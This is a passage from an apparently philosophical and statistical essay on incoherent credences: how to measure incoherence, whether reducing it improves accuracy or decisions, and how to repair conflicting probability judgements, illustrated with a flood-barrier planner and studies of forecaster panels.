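This makes it misleading to compare the scores of a forecaster who answered five questions and one who answered fifty. The second has had many more chances to produce a conflict, and perhaps more closely connected questions. If the first scores 0.02 and the second 0.04, the second may still be the more careful forecaster.

Dividing by the number of questions doesn't solve this. Thimm suggests a version of the summed deviation that is divided this way to keep the score between 0 and 1. The planner's 0.2 over two questions becomes 0.1. If the planner also gives a chance of rain on Friday, any answer fits with the other two, and the average drops to 0.067 although the conflict remains. Anyone could improve their score by answering unrelated questions.

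The stake-capped score also depends on how many propositions a conflict involves. Credences of 0.4 in a flood and 0.5 in no flood leave a gap of 0.1, which the bettor exploits with two stakes for a score of 0.05. The two-river forecaster's gap is also 0.1, but the bettor needs four stakes to exploit it, so the score is 0.025. Both forecasters score 0.1 on the summed deviation. Two forecasters, or one forecaster on two dates, should therefore answer the same questions if their scores are to be compared.

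## Deciding whether reducing the conflict is worth it

Removing the conflict in (0.3, 0.5) takes the planner's time, and perhaps a hydrologist's fee. It is worth doing if the new credences would be more accurate or lead to better choices. Staffel argues that lower incoherence brings both advantages. As *Settling the Unsettled* summarises the case, less incoherent credences lose less to Dutch books, which makes them better guides to action, and certain ways of becoming coherent guarantee greater accuracy. The claim about accuracy rests on a theorem, but the claim about action has proved harder to defend.

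### Moving straight towards coherence

The theorem comes from De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*. Let c be an incoherent set of credences and c\* the nearest coherent set. An agent who moves a fraction λ of the way from c to c\* in a straight line arrives at

c_λ = (1 − λ)c + λc\*.

However small the move, it lowers incoherence and raises accuracy in every possible world. For the planner, with accuracy measured by the Brier score, the move looks like this:

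| Fraction of the way | Credences in (flood, no flood) | Squared distance from coherence | Score if it floods | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Half | (0.35, 0.55) | 0.005 | 0.725 | 0.325 |
| All | (0.4, 0.6) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

A planner who stops halfway through the move still gets three quarters of the gain in accuracy.

For the Brier score, the proof takes only a few lines. Write d for c − c\*. The score in world w is the squared distance from c_λ to w, which is

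|w − c_λ|² = |w − c\*|² − 2(1 − λ) d · (w − c\*) + (1 − λ)²|d|².

As in the first section, d · (w − c\*) is never above zero. The middle term is therefore never negative, and it shrinks or stays at zero as λ grows. The last term always shrinks, so the total score falls in every world.

For other scoring rules, the distance from c to a coherent set y is the extra penalty, under that rule, that an agent with credences y would expect from reporting c instead. With this distance, the theorem holds for rules that are continuous, proper and *convex*. A rule is convex if each equal step away from the truth adds at least as much to the penalty as the step before. Under the Brier score, for example, lowering the credence in a truth from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.03 to the penalty, and lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 0.17.

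This left open whether the same move also protects the agent against bettors. In 2018 De Bona and Staffel showed that there is a way of approaching coherence that both increases accuracy and reduces Dutch book losses. To see why the losses fall under the stake limits of the previous section, let p be the coherent point nearest to c by whichever distance matches the bettor's limit. The mixture (1 − λ)p + λc\* is also coherent, and its distance from c_λ is 1 − λ times the distance from p to c. Going halfway therefore cuts the guaranteed loss at least in half. With one ticket of each kind, the planner's loss drops from 0.2 to 0.1.

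That argument holds even if c\* isn't the nearest coherent point. Moving towards any coherent point reduces the sure loss in the same way, so the planner can't use the sure loss to choose among them.

### Less incoherent without being more accurate

The 2017 theorem compares an agent's credences only with others on one straight line. Suppose a second planner gives "flood" 0.7 and "no flood" 0.35. These add up to 1.05, so the second planner is much less incoherent than the first, with a squared distance of 0.00125 against 0.02. But if the river doesn't flood, the first planner is more accurate, scoring 0.34 against the second's 0.91. If it does flood, the second planner is more accurate, scoring 0.21 against the first's 0.74. Neither planner dominates the other, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the less incoherent one. De Bona and Staffel describe the ideals of more accuracy and less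 incoherence as compatible but not equivalent.

A principle called *Graded Accuracy Dominance* would make every such comparison count. It starts from another reading of De Bona and Staffel's measures. The distance from c to the nearest coherent credences equals the largest amount of accuracy that c is certain to miss, meaning that some single alternative does better by at least that amount in every world. The first planner, whose credences are (0.3, 0.5), misses 0.02, because (0.4, 0.6) scores 0.02 better in both worlds. No alternative can beat (0.3, 0.5) by more than 0.02 in both worlds. Someone with credences (0.4, 0.6) expects (0.3, 0.5) to score exactly 0.02 worse than their own credences, so they would have to expect such an alternative to beat their own, and they expect no alternative to do that.

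According to Graded Accuracy Dominance, an agent who misses less guaranteed accuracy is in some sense better off epistemically than one who misses more. The second planner, who misses only 0.00125, would be better off in that sense. All differences in these incoherence scores matter if and only if the principle is true.

No conclusive argument supports the principle, but it has some intuitive appeal. If one office overpays by 0.9 for a barrier and another overpays by 0.1 for the same barrier, the first has made the worse mistake. However, the first office may have been right to want a barrier, while the second may have built its barrier on a river that never floods. The size of the avoidable waste is only part of what we want to know about a decision, and I would say the same of credences, since (0.7, 0.35) wastes very little accuracy but may still be a terrible forecast.

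### A repair that makes the choice worse

The link between avoiding Dutch books and making good choices is even weaker. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek (2022) points out that a conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be perfectly coherent. Both are then safe from Dutch books, but nobody would choose to be guided by the conspiracy theorist.

Konek's main example builds on work by Easwaran and Fitelson and by the philosopher James Joyce. In it, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads and has no other relevant evidence. He has a credence of 0.2 in heads and also 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent pair is (0.5, 0.5). Moving to it would lower his Brier score from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin lands, and would lower his sure loss, divided by the total stakes, from 0.3 to zero.

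Joshua now has to choose between two options:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 3 | 4 |
| Risky option | −1 | 6 |

If x is the probability of heads, the safe option is worth 3x + 4(1 − x) = 4 − x on average, and the risky option is worth −x + 6(1 − x) = 6 − 7x. The risky option is better when x is below 1/3. At the true chance of 0.2, it is worth 4.6 and the safe option is worth 3.8, so Joshua should choose the risky option.

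The risky option is better only if the probability of tails is above 2/3. His credence of 0.2 in heads implies that this probability is 0.8, so he should take the risky option if he acts on that credence. If he acts on his credence of 0.2 in tails, he should take the safe option. Konek evaluates a pair of credences by finding the choice that each would lead to and adding up the average payoffs of those choices, calculated with the true chances.

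| Credences in (heads, tails) | Sure loss per unit staked | Choice by the heads credence | Choice by the tails credence | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.3 | Risky, 4.6 | Safe, 3.8 | 8.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | Safe, 3.8 | Safe, 3.8 | 7.6 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | Risky, 4.6 | Risky, 4.6 | 9.2 |
| (0.2, 0.794) | 0.003 | Risky, 4.6 | Risky, 4.6 | 9.2 |

As Joshua moves to (0.5, 0.5), his credence in heads rises past 1/3, so acting on it now leads him to choose the wrong option. His credence in tails also rises, but only to 0.5, short of the 2/3 at which acting on it would lead him to the right one. He loses the one credence that guided him correctly and gains only protection from bettors.

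Joyce replies that Joshua was never obliged to adopt credences just because they dominate his own. On the Brier score, the coherent pairs that dominate (0.2, 0.2) all put heads between about 0.42 and 0.58, and with any of them he would choose the safe option. Joshua should instead move towards the known chances, (0.2, 0.8). Halfway there he would be at (0.2, 0.5), and halfway to (0.5, 0.5) he would be at (0.35, 0.35). Both points have a sure loss of 0.15 per unit staked, but the expected Brier score, by the true chances, is 0.41 at the first and 0.545 at the second. Moving to (0.2, 0.5) would raise his score from 0.68 to 0.89 if the coin landed heads. Joshua knows that this is unlikely, so he has no reason to insist on a guaranteed improvement.

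The result doesn't depend on the particular payoffs. Any choice between two options that depends on this coin has a threshold for the probability of heads, and a credence leads to the better option if it lies on the same side of the threshold as the chance. Moving a credence closer to the chance can't take it to the wrong side. So in every such choice, Joshua chooses at least as well with (0.2, 0.794), which a bettor can exploit, as with (0.5, 0.5), and sometimes better.

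The same thing can happen to the planner. If long river records show that the chance of a flood is 0.3, moving to (0.4, 0.6) removes the Dutch book but makes the planner spend 3.9 on a barrier when going without one costs 3 on average.

Staffel recommends moving to the nearest coherent credences only to agents with no information about which credence deserves more revision. She doesn't offer general advice about how to improve, as Konek acknowledges. The example therefore doesn't affect the theorem about accuracy, but it does undermine the use of Dutch book losses to measure how good credences are for making decisions.

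### Guidance value

Konek's replacement is *guidance value*, which measures the quality of the choices that a set of credences recommends across the decisions an agent may face. For example, suppose the planner doesn't yet know the price of the barrier, and every price from 0 to 10 is equally likely. An unprotected flood still costs 10. A planner who puts the probability of a flood at x will build if the price is below 10x.

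The planner rejects the more expensive barriers, which is a mistake if it floods, and builds the cheaper ones, which is a mistake if it doesn't. Averaged over all the prices, the planner falls short of the best choice by 5(1 − x)² in a flood and by 5x² without one. These are the Brier penalties for a credence of x, multiplied by five. The Brier score therefore measures the quality of choices as well as accuracy, as long as all thresholds are equally likely.

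In general, let m(q) be the weight on decisions whose threshold is q. The average shortfall of a credence x is then

g₁(x) = ∫ (1 − q) m(q) dq, taken from x to 1, if the proposition is true, and

g₀(x) = ∫ q m(q) dq, taken from 0 to x, if it is false.

A constant weight gives a multiple of the Brier score. The weight 1/(q(1 − q)), which emphasises very low and very high thresholds, gives the logarithmic score. Konek proves, following work by Schervish, Benjamin Levinstein and Richard Pettigrew, that the result is a proper scoring rule if the average payoffs are finite and every region of possible decisions has some weight. The theorem of Predd and colleagues then implies that, for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones guide choices better on average in every world.

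Suppose the planner relies on each of the two credences half the time. With (0.3, 0.5), the average shortfall is 1.85 in a flood and 0.85 without one. With (0.4, 0.6), it is 1.80 and 0.80. Before knowing the price of the barrier, the planner therefore gains 0.05 from the repair whether or not there is a flood. That would not pay for much of a hydrologist's time.

Konek also wants a version of Staffel's conclusion in which one move towards coherence improves both accuracy and guidance. This is harder because the agent may need different scoring rules for the two. Credences of 0.9 in a flood and 0.2 in no flood, for example, add up to 1.1, so both have to come down. The table shows how far the second credence must fall, for each 0.01 that the first falls, for the score to improve whether or not there is a flood. The spherical score is another proper rule.

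| Scoring rule | Required fall in the second credence |
|---|---|
| Brier | Between 0.005 and 0.011 |
| Logarithmic | Between 0.009 and 0.020 |
| Spherical | Between 0.004 and 0.008 |

The Brier range overlaps with each of the others, so an agent who measures either guidance or accuracy by the Brier score can find a small move that improves both. The logarithmic and spherical ranges don't overlap, so an agent who measures guidance by the logarithmic score and accuracy by the spherical score can't guarantee an improvement in both.

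Konek assumes that the two rules are always similar enough for the ranges to overlap, and calls this the *Similarity Postulate*. Konek does not fully defend it and admits that it is not obvious how to do so. The proof also covers only a single proposition and its negation, and only decisions between two options. In Konek's view, incoherent credences don't determine estimates for more complicated decisions.

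Konek holds that the weights should reflect how likely the agent is to face each decision, not how much the agent cares about it. Giving a decision extra weight because it matters more to the agent, who may never face it, would be wishful thinking. But because the weights depend on likelihood, they change whenever the agent learns which decision is coming. Once the planner knows that the barrier costs 3.9, all the weight is on the threshold of 0.39 and the theorem's condition fails. The planner then decides well if their credence is on the right side of 0.39, however far it is from coherence.

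### Updating and luck

In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic proposes that if one agent is less incoherent than another, and both respond properly to the same evidence, the first shouldn't become more incoherent than the second just because of what the evidence happened to be. He calls this requirement *comparative consistency*.

In his counterexample, two agents have opinions about θ, a coin's chance of landing tails, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A *density* spreads an agent's credence over this range and is coherent only if it is never negative and the area under it is 1. After a toss, each agent multiplies their density by the probability of the result, which is θ for tails and 1 − θ for heads.

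| Density before the toss | Area before the toss | Area after tails | Area after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: 1/(1 − θ) | Infinite | Infinite | 1 |
| Agent B: 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) | 3.14 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

Agent B starts out less incoherent than agent A and stays that way if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, agent A becomes perfectly coherent and agent B is now the more incoherent of the two. Each agent reasons equally well whichever way the coin lands. The same reversal can happen after any finite number of tosses, but it requires a run of heads that becomes less likely as the number of tosses grows.

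Babic's argument depends largely on leaving out the step that normally ends Bayes' rule, dividing the density by its area to bring the area back to 1. Without that step, a coherent agent can become incoherent too. Someone who starts with a density of 1 everywhere and sees tails ends up with a density of θ, whose area is 1/2. Babic accepts this, but replies that dividing would erase the incoherence that De Bona and Staffel want to compare. If everyone divides, the only question left is whether the area is finite, and there are no degrees of incoherence to compare.

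A defender can also reject the updating rule. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, note that the standard rule is undefined for agents whose starting credences are incoherent, and develop a different test for updating plans. Babic answers that his version of the rule keeps agents' expected future credences equal to their present ones, which he considers an important virtue, and that it is unclear how any other rule could do this. A defender could also reply that incoherence scores evaluate credences only at one time. Babic responds that an agent's present credences already include commitments about what to think after heads and after tails.

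I think the example shows less about ordinary planning than it seems to. Agent A's trouble comes from an infinite area, whereas a planner with positive credences in a flood and in no flood can always divide each by their sum. Babic's warning still partly applies, because a score that is low today may not stay low after the next set of river data.

### When coherent methods are less accurate

Thorstad (2021), in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, asks which methods of forming credences are best, rather than which credences are best. People and institutions have limited time and attention, and Thorstad argues that the methods most likely to produce accurate judgements are often not the most likely to produce coherent ones.

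One of Thorstad's examples is a person buying a car with automatic transmission. A very simple rule is to buy the cheapest one and look at safety only to break ties. A better rule is to choose the safer car when prices differ by less than $1,000.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

Under the better rule, the buyer chooses A over B and B over C, because the cars in each pair are close in price and the first is safer. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so the buyer chooses C over A, which makes the preferences circular. This never happens under the simple rule, because the buyer always chooses the cheaper car, no matter how dangerous it is.

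The same problem affects judgements of fact. Someone guessing which of two cities is larger might go through a list of clues, such as whether a city has an airport, and stop at the first clue that favours one of them. Waiting until one city is two clues ahead makes the guess less dependent on a single clue. But with three cities, this rule can produce guesses that go round in a circle, with A judged bigger than B, B bigger than C, and C bigger than A, the same pattern as in the car buyer's preferences.

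Using several methods also creates conflicts. A shopper compares two cereals carefully, picks the muesli, and then buys it out of habit for months while its boxes shrink and its price rises. One week the shopper compares them again and switches to granola. Neither cereal has changed since the week before, so the last two choices imply opposite preferences. A shopper who quickly compared the cereals' quality every week would have been consistent but would still be buying the overpriced muesli.

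Thorstad explains that none of this contradicts De Bona and Staffel's theorem, which compares finished credences regardless of how the agent arrived at them. A planning office could avoid most conflicts by consulting only the hydrologist, but it would then lose whatever the insurer knows.

These examples show that the trade-off can occur. Thorstad claims that it occurs often, though not always, and supports this mainly by arguing that complex and varied methods create more chances for conflict. No one has measured how much accuracy people typically give up for a given gain in coherence. An obvious compromise is to gather judgements by the most informative methods and make them coherent at the end. Thorstad doesn't object to giving coherence some weight then, but doubts that it should have complete priority. The compromise takes little effort for the planner's two numbers, but with a few thousand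 connected judgements, the final step might use up the time that the office needed for gathering evidence.

Thorstad considers three replies from someone who still thinks limited agents should be as coherent as possible. They could call coherence a requirement on how attitudes fit together and admit that it doesn't settle what anyone ought to do. They could insist on coherence even when it makes people's judgements less accurate and their decisions worse, but would then have to explain why people should want it. Or they could weigh coherence against accuracy and good decisions, which requires saying how much each is worth. The last reply is the most promising for a planner, who can estimate the cost of a wrong decision and compare it with the cost of more work.

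### When to stop

Suppose that settling the conflict will leave the planner with a flood probability between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.3, not building costs 3 on average, so a planner who has built the barrier has spent 0.9 too much. At 0.5, not building costs 5 on average, so a planner who hasn't built is 1.1 worse off. Between those probabilities, either mistake costs less. Settling the conflict can help this decision only by preventing the wrong choice, so it is worth at most 1.1, or at most 0.9 to a planner who would otherwise build.

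For other barriers, let the settled probability lie between a and b, let t be the threshold for building, and let L be the cost of an unprotected flood. If t is between a and b, the limit on what settling the conflict is worth is L(t − a) for a planner who would otherwise build and L(b − t) for one who would otherwise not. If a and b are on the same side of t, the limit is zero, as it is for the barriers costing 2 and 6 in the first section. For either of those barriers, the planner should decide without trying to reduce the conflict, unless another decision depends on it.

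The limits assume the worst case, so the planner should usually pay much less. Suppose the planner thinks the answer is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5. The average is 0.4, so without further work the planner builds. Settling the conflict then has an even chance of saving 0.9, so it is worth 0.45. If every value from 0.3 to 0.5 is equally likely, settling the conflict is worth only about 0.20. Its value can't exceed 0.495 under any assumption about where in the range the answer will fall, as long as the planner would otherwise make the choice that looks better on average. These figures require another probability judgement, about how the conflict will turn out, and a planner who doesn't trust that judgement can use the limits of 0.9 or 1.1 instead.

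Partial progress may be worth nothing here, even though it improves accuracy. On the straight line from (0.3, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6), the planner's two credences support opposite choices about the barrier until the credence in a flood reaches 0.39, nine tenths of the way. By then the planner has made 99 per cent of the available gain in Brier score and removed 90 per cent of the sure loss.

The rule depends on the range being right. If the hydrologist might give a figure of 0.1 or 0.8, the loss from a wrong choice could be 2.9 or 4.1, and the planner has more reason to ask. But the extra value of asking comes from new evidence about the river, which the planner could want even with coherent credences.

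The limit also depends on how often the planner will use the answer. An office that needs the same flood probability for twenty identical barriers can multiply all of these figures by twenty. This raises the limit from 1.1 to 22, so a hydrologist's fee of 5, which would be far too high for one barrier, may be worth paying.

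## Repairing the judgements before choosing

An agent can remove a conflict by replacing its credences with coherent ones and then choosing in the ordinary way. The planner, who gives 0.3 to a flood and 0.5 to no flood, needs to settle only the probability of a flood, p, because the probability of no flood must then be 1 − p. Building the barrier is worthwhile if p is above 0.39. Reasonable methods of repair give values of p from 0.35 to 0.40, so whether the planner should build depends on the method.

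### Five repairs of the same two numbers

*Normalising* divides each credence by the total. If q_i is a stated credence and p_i the repaired one, then

p_i = q_i / (q_1 + … + q_n).

The planner's credences add up to 0.8, so dividing each by 0.8 gives 0.375 for a flood and 0.625 for no flood, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 5. Normalising works only for a list of events of which exactly one must happen. It doesn't help the forecaster with two rivers, whose four credences don't have to add up to any particular number.

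*Projection* moves the credences to the nearest coherent point, so it works for any list of propositions. With squared distance there is always exactly one such point, and *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* gives conditions under which the same holds for other measures. If exactly one of n events must happen, every credence moves by the same amount:

p_i = q_i + (1 − total) / n,

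as long as no result falls below zero. The planner's gap of 0.2 splits into two changes of 0.1, which gives 0.4 for a flood.

A planner who trusts one judgement more can give it a larger weight and minimise w_1(p_1 − q_1)² + … + w_n(p_n − q_n)². Each credence then moves by a share of the gap proportional to 1/w_i. If the flood judgement has three times the weight of the other, it rises by a quarter of the gap, to 0.35.

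The planner can also average on another scale. The *log-odds* of a credence q are ln(q/(1 − q)), which is zero at 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit. The credence of 0.3 in a flood has log-odds of −0.85, and the credence of 0.5 in no flood implies log-odds of 0 for a flood. Their average of −0.42 corresponds to a probability of 0.396. (This amounts to geometric averaging, which some of the optimisers discussed later also use.)

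Minimising the summed deviation doesn't give a single answer here, because every value from 0.3 to 0.5 gives the same minimum sum. Linear programming software will still return one of these values, often an end of the range, and an office that doesn't check for ties may mistake it for the only solution.

| Repair | Probability of a flood | Average cost of not building | Choice at 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
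| Normalising | 0.375 | 3.75 | Do not build |
| Nearest point by squared distance | 0.40 | 4.00 | Build |
| The same, with triple weight on the flood judgement | 0.35 | 3.50 | Do not build |
| Averaging the log-odds | 0.396 | 3.96 | Build |
| Smallest summed deviation | 0.3 to 0.5 | 3 to 5 | Undetermined |

The planner has the same evidence about the river in every row, but the action depends on the weights and on whether the repair preserves ratios or spreads the gap evenly. With squared distance, the choice switches when the flood judgement has (0.5 − 0.39)/(0.39 − 0.3), or about 1.22, times the weight of the other. A planner who trusts the two judgements "about equally" may not be able to say whether the ratio of their weights is above or below 1.22.

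### Judgements as noisy readings

The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1954 that probability theory helps people find inconsistencies in their opinions but not decide which opinion to change. He thought people give up the opinions they are less sure of, but he knew of no way to make "sure" and "unsure" precise. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, answered by treating the person as a measuring instrument. A surveyor's readings of angles and distances never quite fit plane geometry, so the surveyor adjusts them until they do. Similarly, a person's stated credences could be coherent ones plus errors made in putting them into numbers.

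Suppose that the errors average zero, are independent of one another and follow normal distributions with variances σ_i². If the planner has no other information about the underlying credences π_i, the best estimates of them approximately minimise

(q_1 − π_1)²/σ_1² + … + (q_n − π_n)²/σ_n².

This is the weighted repair with w_i = 1/σ_i². Giving the flood judgement three times the weight therefore means thinking that its error has a third of the variance, so its typical error is 0.58 times as large.

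Lindley and colleagues found the weights by asking a subject who had estimated the probabilities of various causes of his own death to give a range around each number. They assumed that the typical errors were proportional to the widths of the ranges. His five probabilities added up to 0.83, so an unweighted repair raised each by 0.034. If a planner says "0.3, give or take 0.05" and "0.5, give or take 0.1", the first judgement gets four times the weight of the second, so the repaired probability is 0.34 and the planner shouldn't build.

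On this view, an extra judgement can be valuable even if it conflicts with the others. In one example, someone puts the probability of an energy crisis at 0.7. Asked separately, they give 0.5 if effective new solar methods arrive and 0.8 if they don't, and the chance of the methods arriving is known to be 0.5. The last three numbers imply a probability of 0.65. Averaging the two conditional judgements halves the error variance, so 0.65 gets twice the weight of the direct answer and the reconciled probability is 0.67. Its precision, the inverse of the variance, is three times that of the direct answer.

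That gain depends on the errors being independent, and they won't be if someone thinks about the same oil embargo while answering every question. If the errors have correlations of 0.5, the reconciled probability is still 0.67 but its precision rises by only half. A repaired number can therefore look much more reliable than it is. Even with independent errors of 0.05 in each of the planner's judgements, the repaired 0.40 would have a typical error of 0.035, several times its distance from the threshold.

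The model also assumes that coherent credences lie behind the stated ones, which is doubtful for someone who has never compared the two questions. Lindley and colleagues raise a related objection to their own method. It needs a coherent investigator to process an incoherent subject's answers, and if the investigator's own probabilities conflict, someone must repair those first. They reply that the regress has to stop somewhere, and that a person can be careless when answering but careful when checking the answers with pencil and paper. Their reply seems fair for two numbers, but less so for a long list of variances and correlations, which they admit may be hard to obtain.

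Even a perfect reconstruction of what the planner believes may not be the best estimate of the chance that the river will flood. In another of their examples, a subject gives 0.6 to an event and 0.3 to its complement, which reconcile to a credence of 0.65 in the event. An investigator who thinks this subject usually favours the correct outcome, but too cautiously, might reasonably raise that to 0.77. The investigator should act on the reconciled credence only if they would have adopted the subject's coherent credence on learning it.

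Assuming normal errors works badly when one judgement is far from the rest, because squaring the distances gives that judgement a large influence on how the others are adjusted. *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* illustrates the advantages of using t-distributions instead, which allow for occasional large errors. This would help little with the planner's two numbers, since neither is obviously the outlier.

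### Why projection improves accuracy

The argument for projection by Predd and colleagues needs no assumptions about errors. It needs only a proper scoring rule, and each such rule has its own measure of distance, a *Bregman divergence*. Let φ(x) be minus the penalty that an agent with credence x expects from reporting x. For the Brier score, φ(x) = x² − x. The curve φ bends upwards, and the divergence is the height of the curve at y above the tangent drawn at x:

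d(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

The divergence between two lists of credences is the sum of the divergences between corresponding credences. With the Brier score, d(y, x) is (y − x)², so the sum is the ordinary squared distance between the lists.

The penalty for credences c in world w equals d(w, c) plus a number that doesn't depend on c. Now let g be the coherent point with the smallest divergence d(g, c). The coherent set contains the whole straight line from g to w, and moving along it from g can't reduce the divergence from c, because g already has the smallest. Written out with derivatives, that condition becomes

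d(w, g) ≤ d(w, c) − d(g, c).

So projection cuts the penalty by at least d(g, c) in every world. On the Brier score, this is the planner's familiar gain of 0.02. Under the logarithmic score the projection is the log-odds average of 0.396, and the gain is 0.043 whether or not the river floods. (Credences of exactly 0 or 1 can make the divergence infinite, and the proof treats them separately.)

The guarantee applies only if the divergence matches the scoring rule. Normalising to 0.375 raises the planner's Brier penalty from 0.74 to 0.78 if the river floods. But normalising is a projection under another proper rule, with a penalty of x for a falsehood and x − 1 − ln x for a truth, and under that rule it reduces the total penalty by 0.023 whether or not the river floods. The weighted repair to 0.35 is also guaranteed to improve a Brier score that counts errors about "flood" three times. The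 theorem therefore supports 0.35, 0.375, 0.396 and 0.40 equally, each by its own measure. Whichever the planner picks, the improved score may come with a worse decision, as it did with Konek's coin.

### Tests on panels of forecasters

The theorem guarantees some improvement but not a large one. Most of the evidence on its size comes from panels of forecasters, who may each be incoherent and who also disagree with one another. The *coherent approximation principle* is to pool all their forecasts and find the coherent set with the smallest total squared distance from them. The blog post *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) credits the principle to Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi and relates it to an ideal of "minimal mutilation" of the experts' opinions.

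If everyone's judgements are coherent and cover the same questions, the result is their plain average. The principle also works when people skip questions, which *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) presents as an important reason to use it.

In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues tested the idea on five panels with 160 members in all. Each person judged 34 events, of which 10 were simple and 24 were combinations such as "this stock rises and that one doesn't". The table gives the average Brier score per event.

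| Panel | People | As stated | Each person repaired alone | Plain average | All repaired together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

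Repairing each person's forecasts separately cut the score by 9 to 19 per cent. Repairing the whole panel's forecasts together cut it by 16 to 31 per cent, but much of that came from combining many opinions, which a plain average also does. The joint repair improved on the plain average by 3 to 14 per cent.

The largest of these gains came from the stock forecasters. Their stated answers scored 0.309, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 0.5 to everything. The joint repair brought their score to 0.245, barely better than that baseline.

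The researchers also measured how much higher the forecasts were for events that happened than for events that didn't. On four of the five panels, this gap was smaller after joint repair than after repairing each person's judgements separately. Part of joint repair's advantage on the Brier score probably came from making forecasts less extreme.

An exact repair of the stock panel's 1,598 forecasts would have taken too long, so Predd and colleagues repaired the forecasts for one small group of related events at a time. Each group contained at most three events, such as "A", "B" and "A and B", and the program cycled through all the groups repeatedly. No step can raise the Brier score, whatever turns out to be true. The scores settled within ten rounds, which took about ten seconds for the stock panel. Conflicts across groups may remain, and the final forecasts may not be the closest to the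 originals among those that are coherent within each group.

Later work repairs forecasters' answers and also gives more influence to coherent forecasters. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) tests such a method on forecasts of a US presidential election. Because some judges deserve more trust than others, the method gives each person the weight e^(−βι), where ι is the straight-line distance from their answers to the nearest coherent ones and β sets how heavily incoherence counts. With β at 10, the planner's distance of 0.141 gives a weight of 0.24, compared with 1 for someone who is coherent.

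*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) reports a study in which 58 psychology students judged the probability of four related statements on each of 60 topics. On one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Thirty students saw the related statements far apart, and 28 saw them together.

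Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed these answers by drawing random groups of up to 100 from the original students, with repetition. They repaired the answers first, so any further gain came from the weights. Coherence weighting reduced the average absolute error by 21.4 per cent compared with equal weights in the best of many combinations of group size and formula, so a new panel should expect a smaller reduction.

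The weights worked better when the related questions were asked far apart. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will give matching answers an hour apart without trying, but one who is guessing probably won't. When the questions are asked together, anyone can make the numbers add up. Coherence on the other 59 topics was a poor guide to accuracy on the remaining one, so high weights seem to go to people who know a particular answer more than to people who are good at probability.

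Collins and colleagues also used data from 2,858 people who worked out probabilities about turtles on a fictional island from statistics they were given. In this data, the error fell by up to 38.0 per cent. But four people had answered 0.5 to everything. Their answers happened to be coherent, so the steepest weights gave them enough influence that larger groups sometimes did worse. A planner who answered 0.5 for a flood and 0.5 for no flood out of ignorance would also get full weight. None of these experiments measured whether anyone made better decisions.

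### Repairing a large set of rules

Many databases contain rules such as "if there is a storm, the probability of a flood is 0.6". Nico Potyka and Matthias Thimm developed a way to repair sets of rules that no probability distribution can satisfy. For a rule that gives A a probability of q if B holds, they measure the violation as P(A and B) − q · P(B). They find the distribution with the smallest total violation, calculated for instance as the sum of the squares, and use it to set the new probabilities in the rules. If several distributions tie, they choose the one with the most entropy, which spreads probability most evenly.

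The table shows how this method changes the four judgements about storms and floods from the discussion of incoherence measures. It compares the results with those from the approach of Lindley and colleagues, which minimises the squared changes in the stated numbers themselves.

| Judgement | Stated | Smallest violation of the rules | Smallest change in the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, if there is a storm | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
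| Flood, if there is no storm | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Storm | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Flood | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Both repairs use least squares and treat the four judgements equally, yet a planner would build the barrier only after using the second. The first multiplies an error in a conditional rule by the probability of its condition, here about a half, so it penalises a change to a conditional rule less than an equal change to the direct judgement of 0.2. If the conditional rules come from careful studies and the 0.2 is a guess, changes to the rules should be penalised more, so the rules need larger weights.

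For a large rule base, the program again has to generate worlds as it needs them or repair small groups of rules in turn.

### How a repair goes wrong

In the storm example, a single low number pulled a conditional probability of 0.6 down to 0.29. With equal weights, a careless judgement can distort a sound one, and the analyst can't detect this from the repaired numbers alone because they are coherent. The analyst should list how far each judgement moved and compare that with its likely error. If the planner's 0.3 is based on forty years of river levels and could hardly be off by more than 0.03, a move to 0.40 is a sign that the weights are wrong.

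Copied judgements cause a similar problem. Suppose the hydrologist's 0.3 also appears in a consultant's report, and the planning office enters both. Minimising squared distance now gives (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3 = 0.367, and the office decides against the barrier without having learned anything about the river. A third copy brings the probability to 0.35, as if the office trusted the hydrologist three times as much. The method of Predd and colleagues likewise weights an event's average forecast by the number of people who forecast it. This is reasonable if they judged independently, but not if they all read the same report. Identical figures from supposedly separate sources may be copies, and the office can check whether they affect the result by deleting the suspected copies and repeating the repair.

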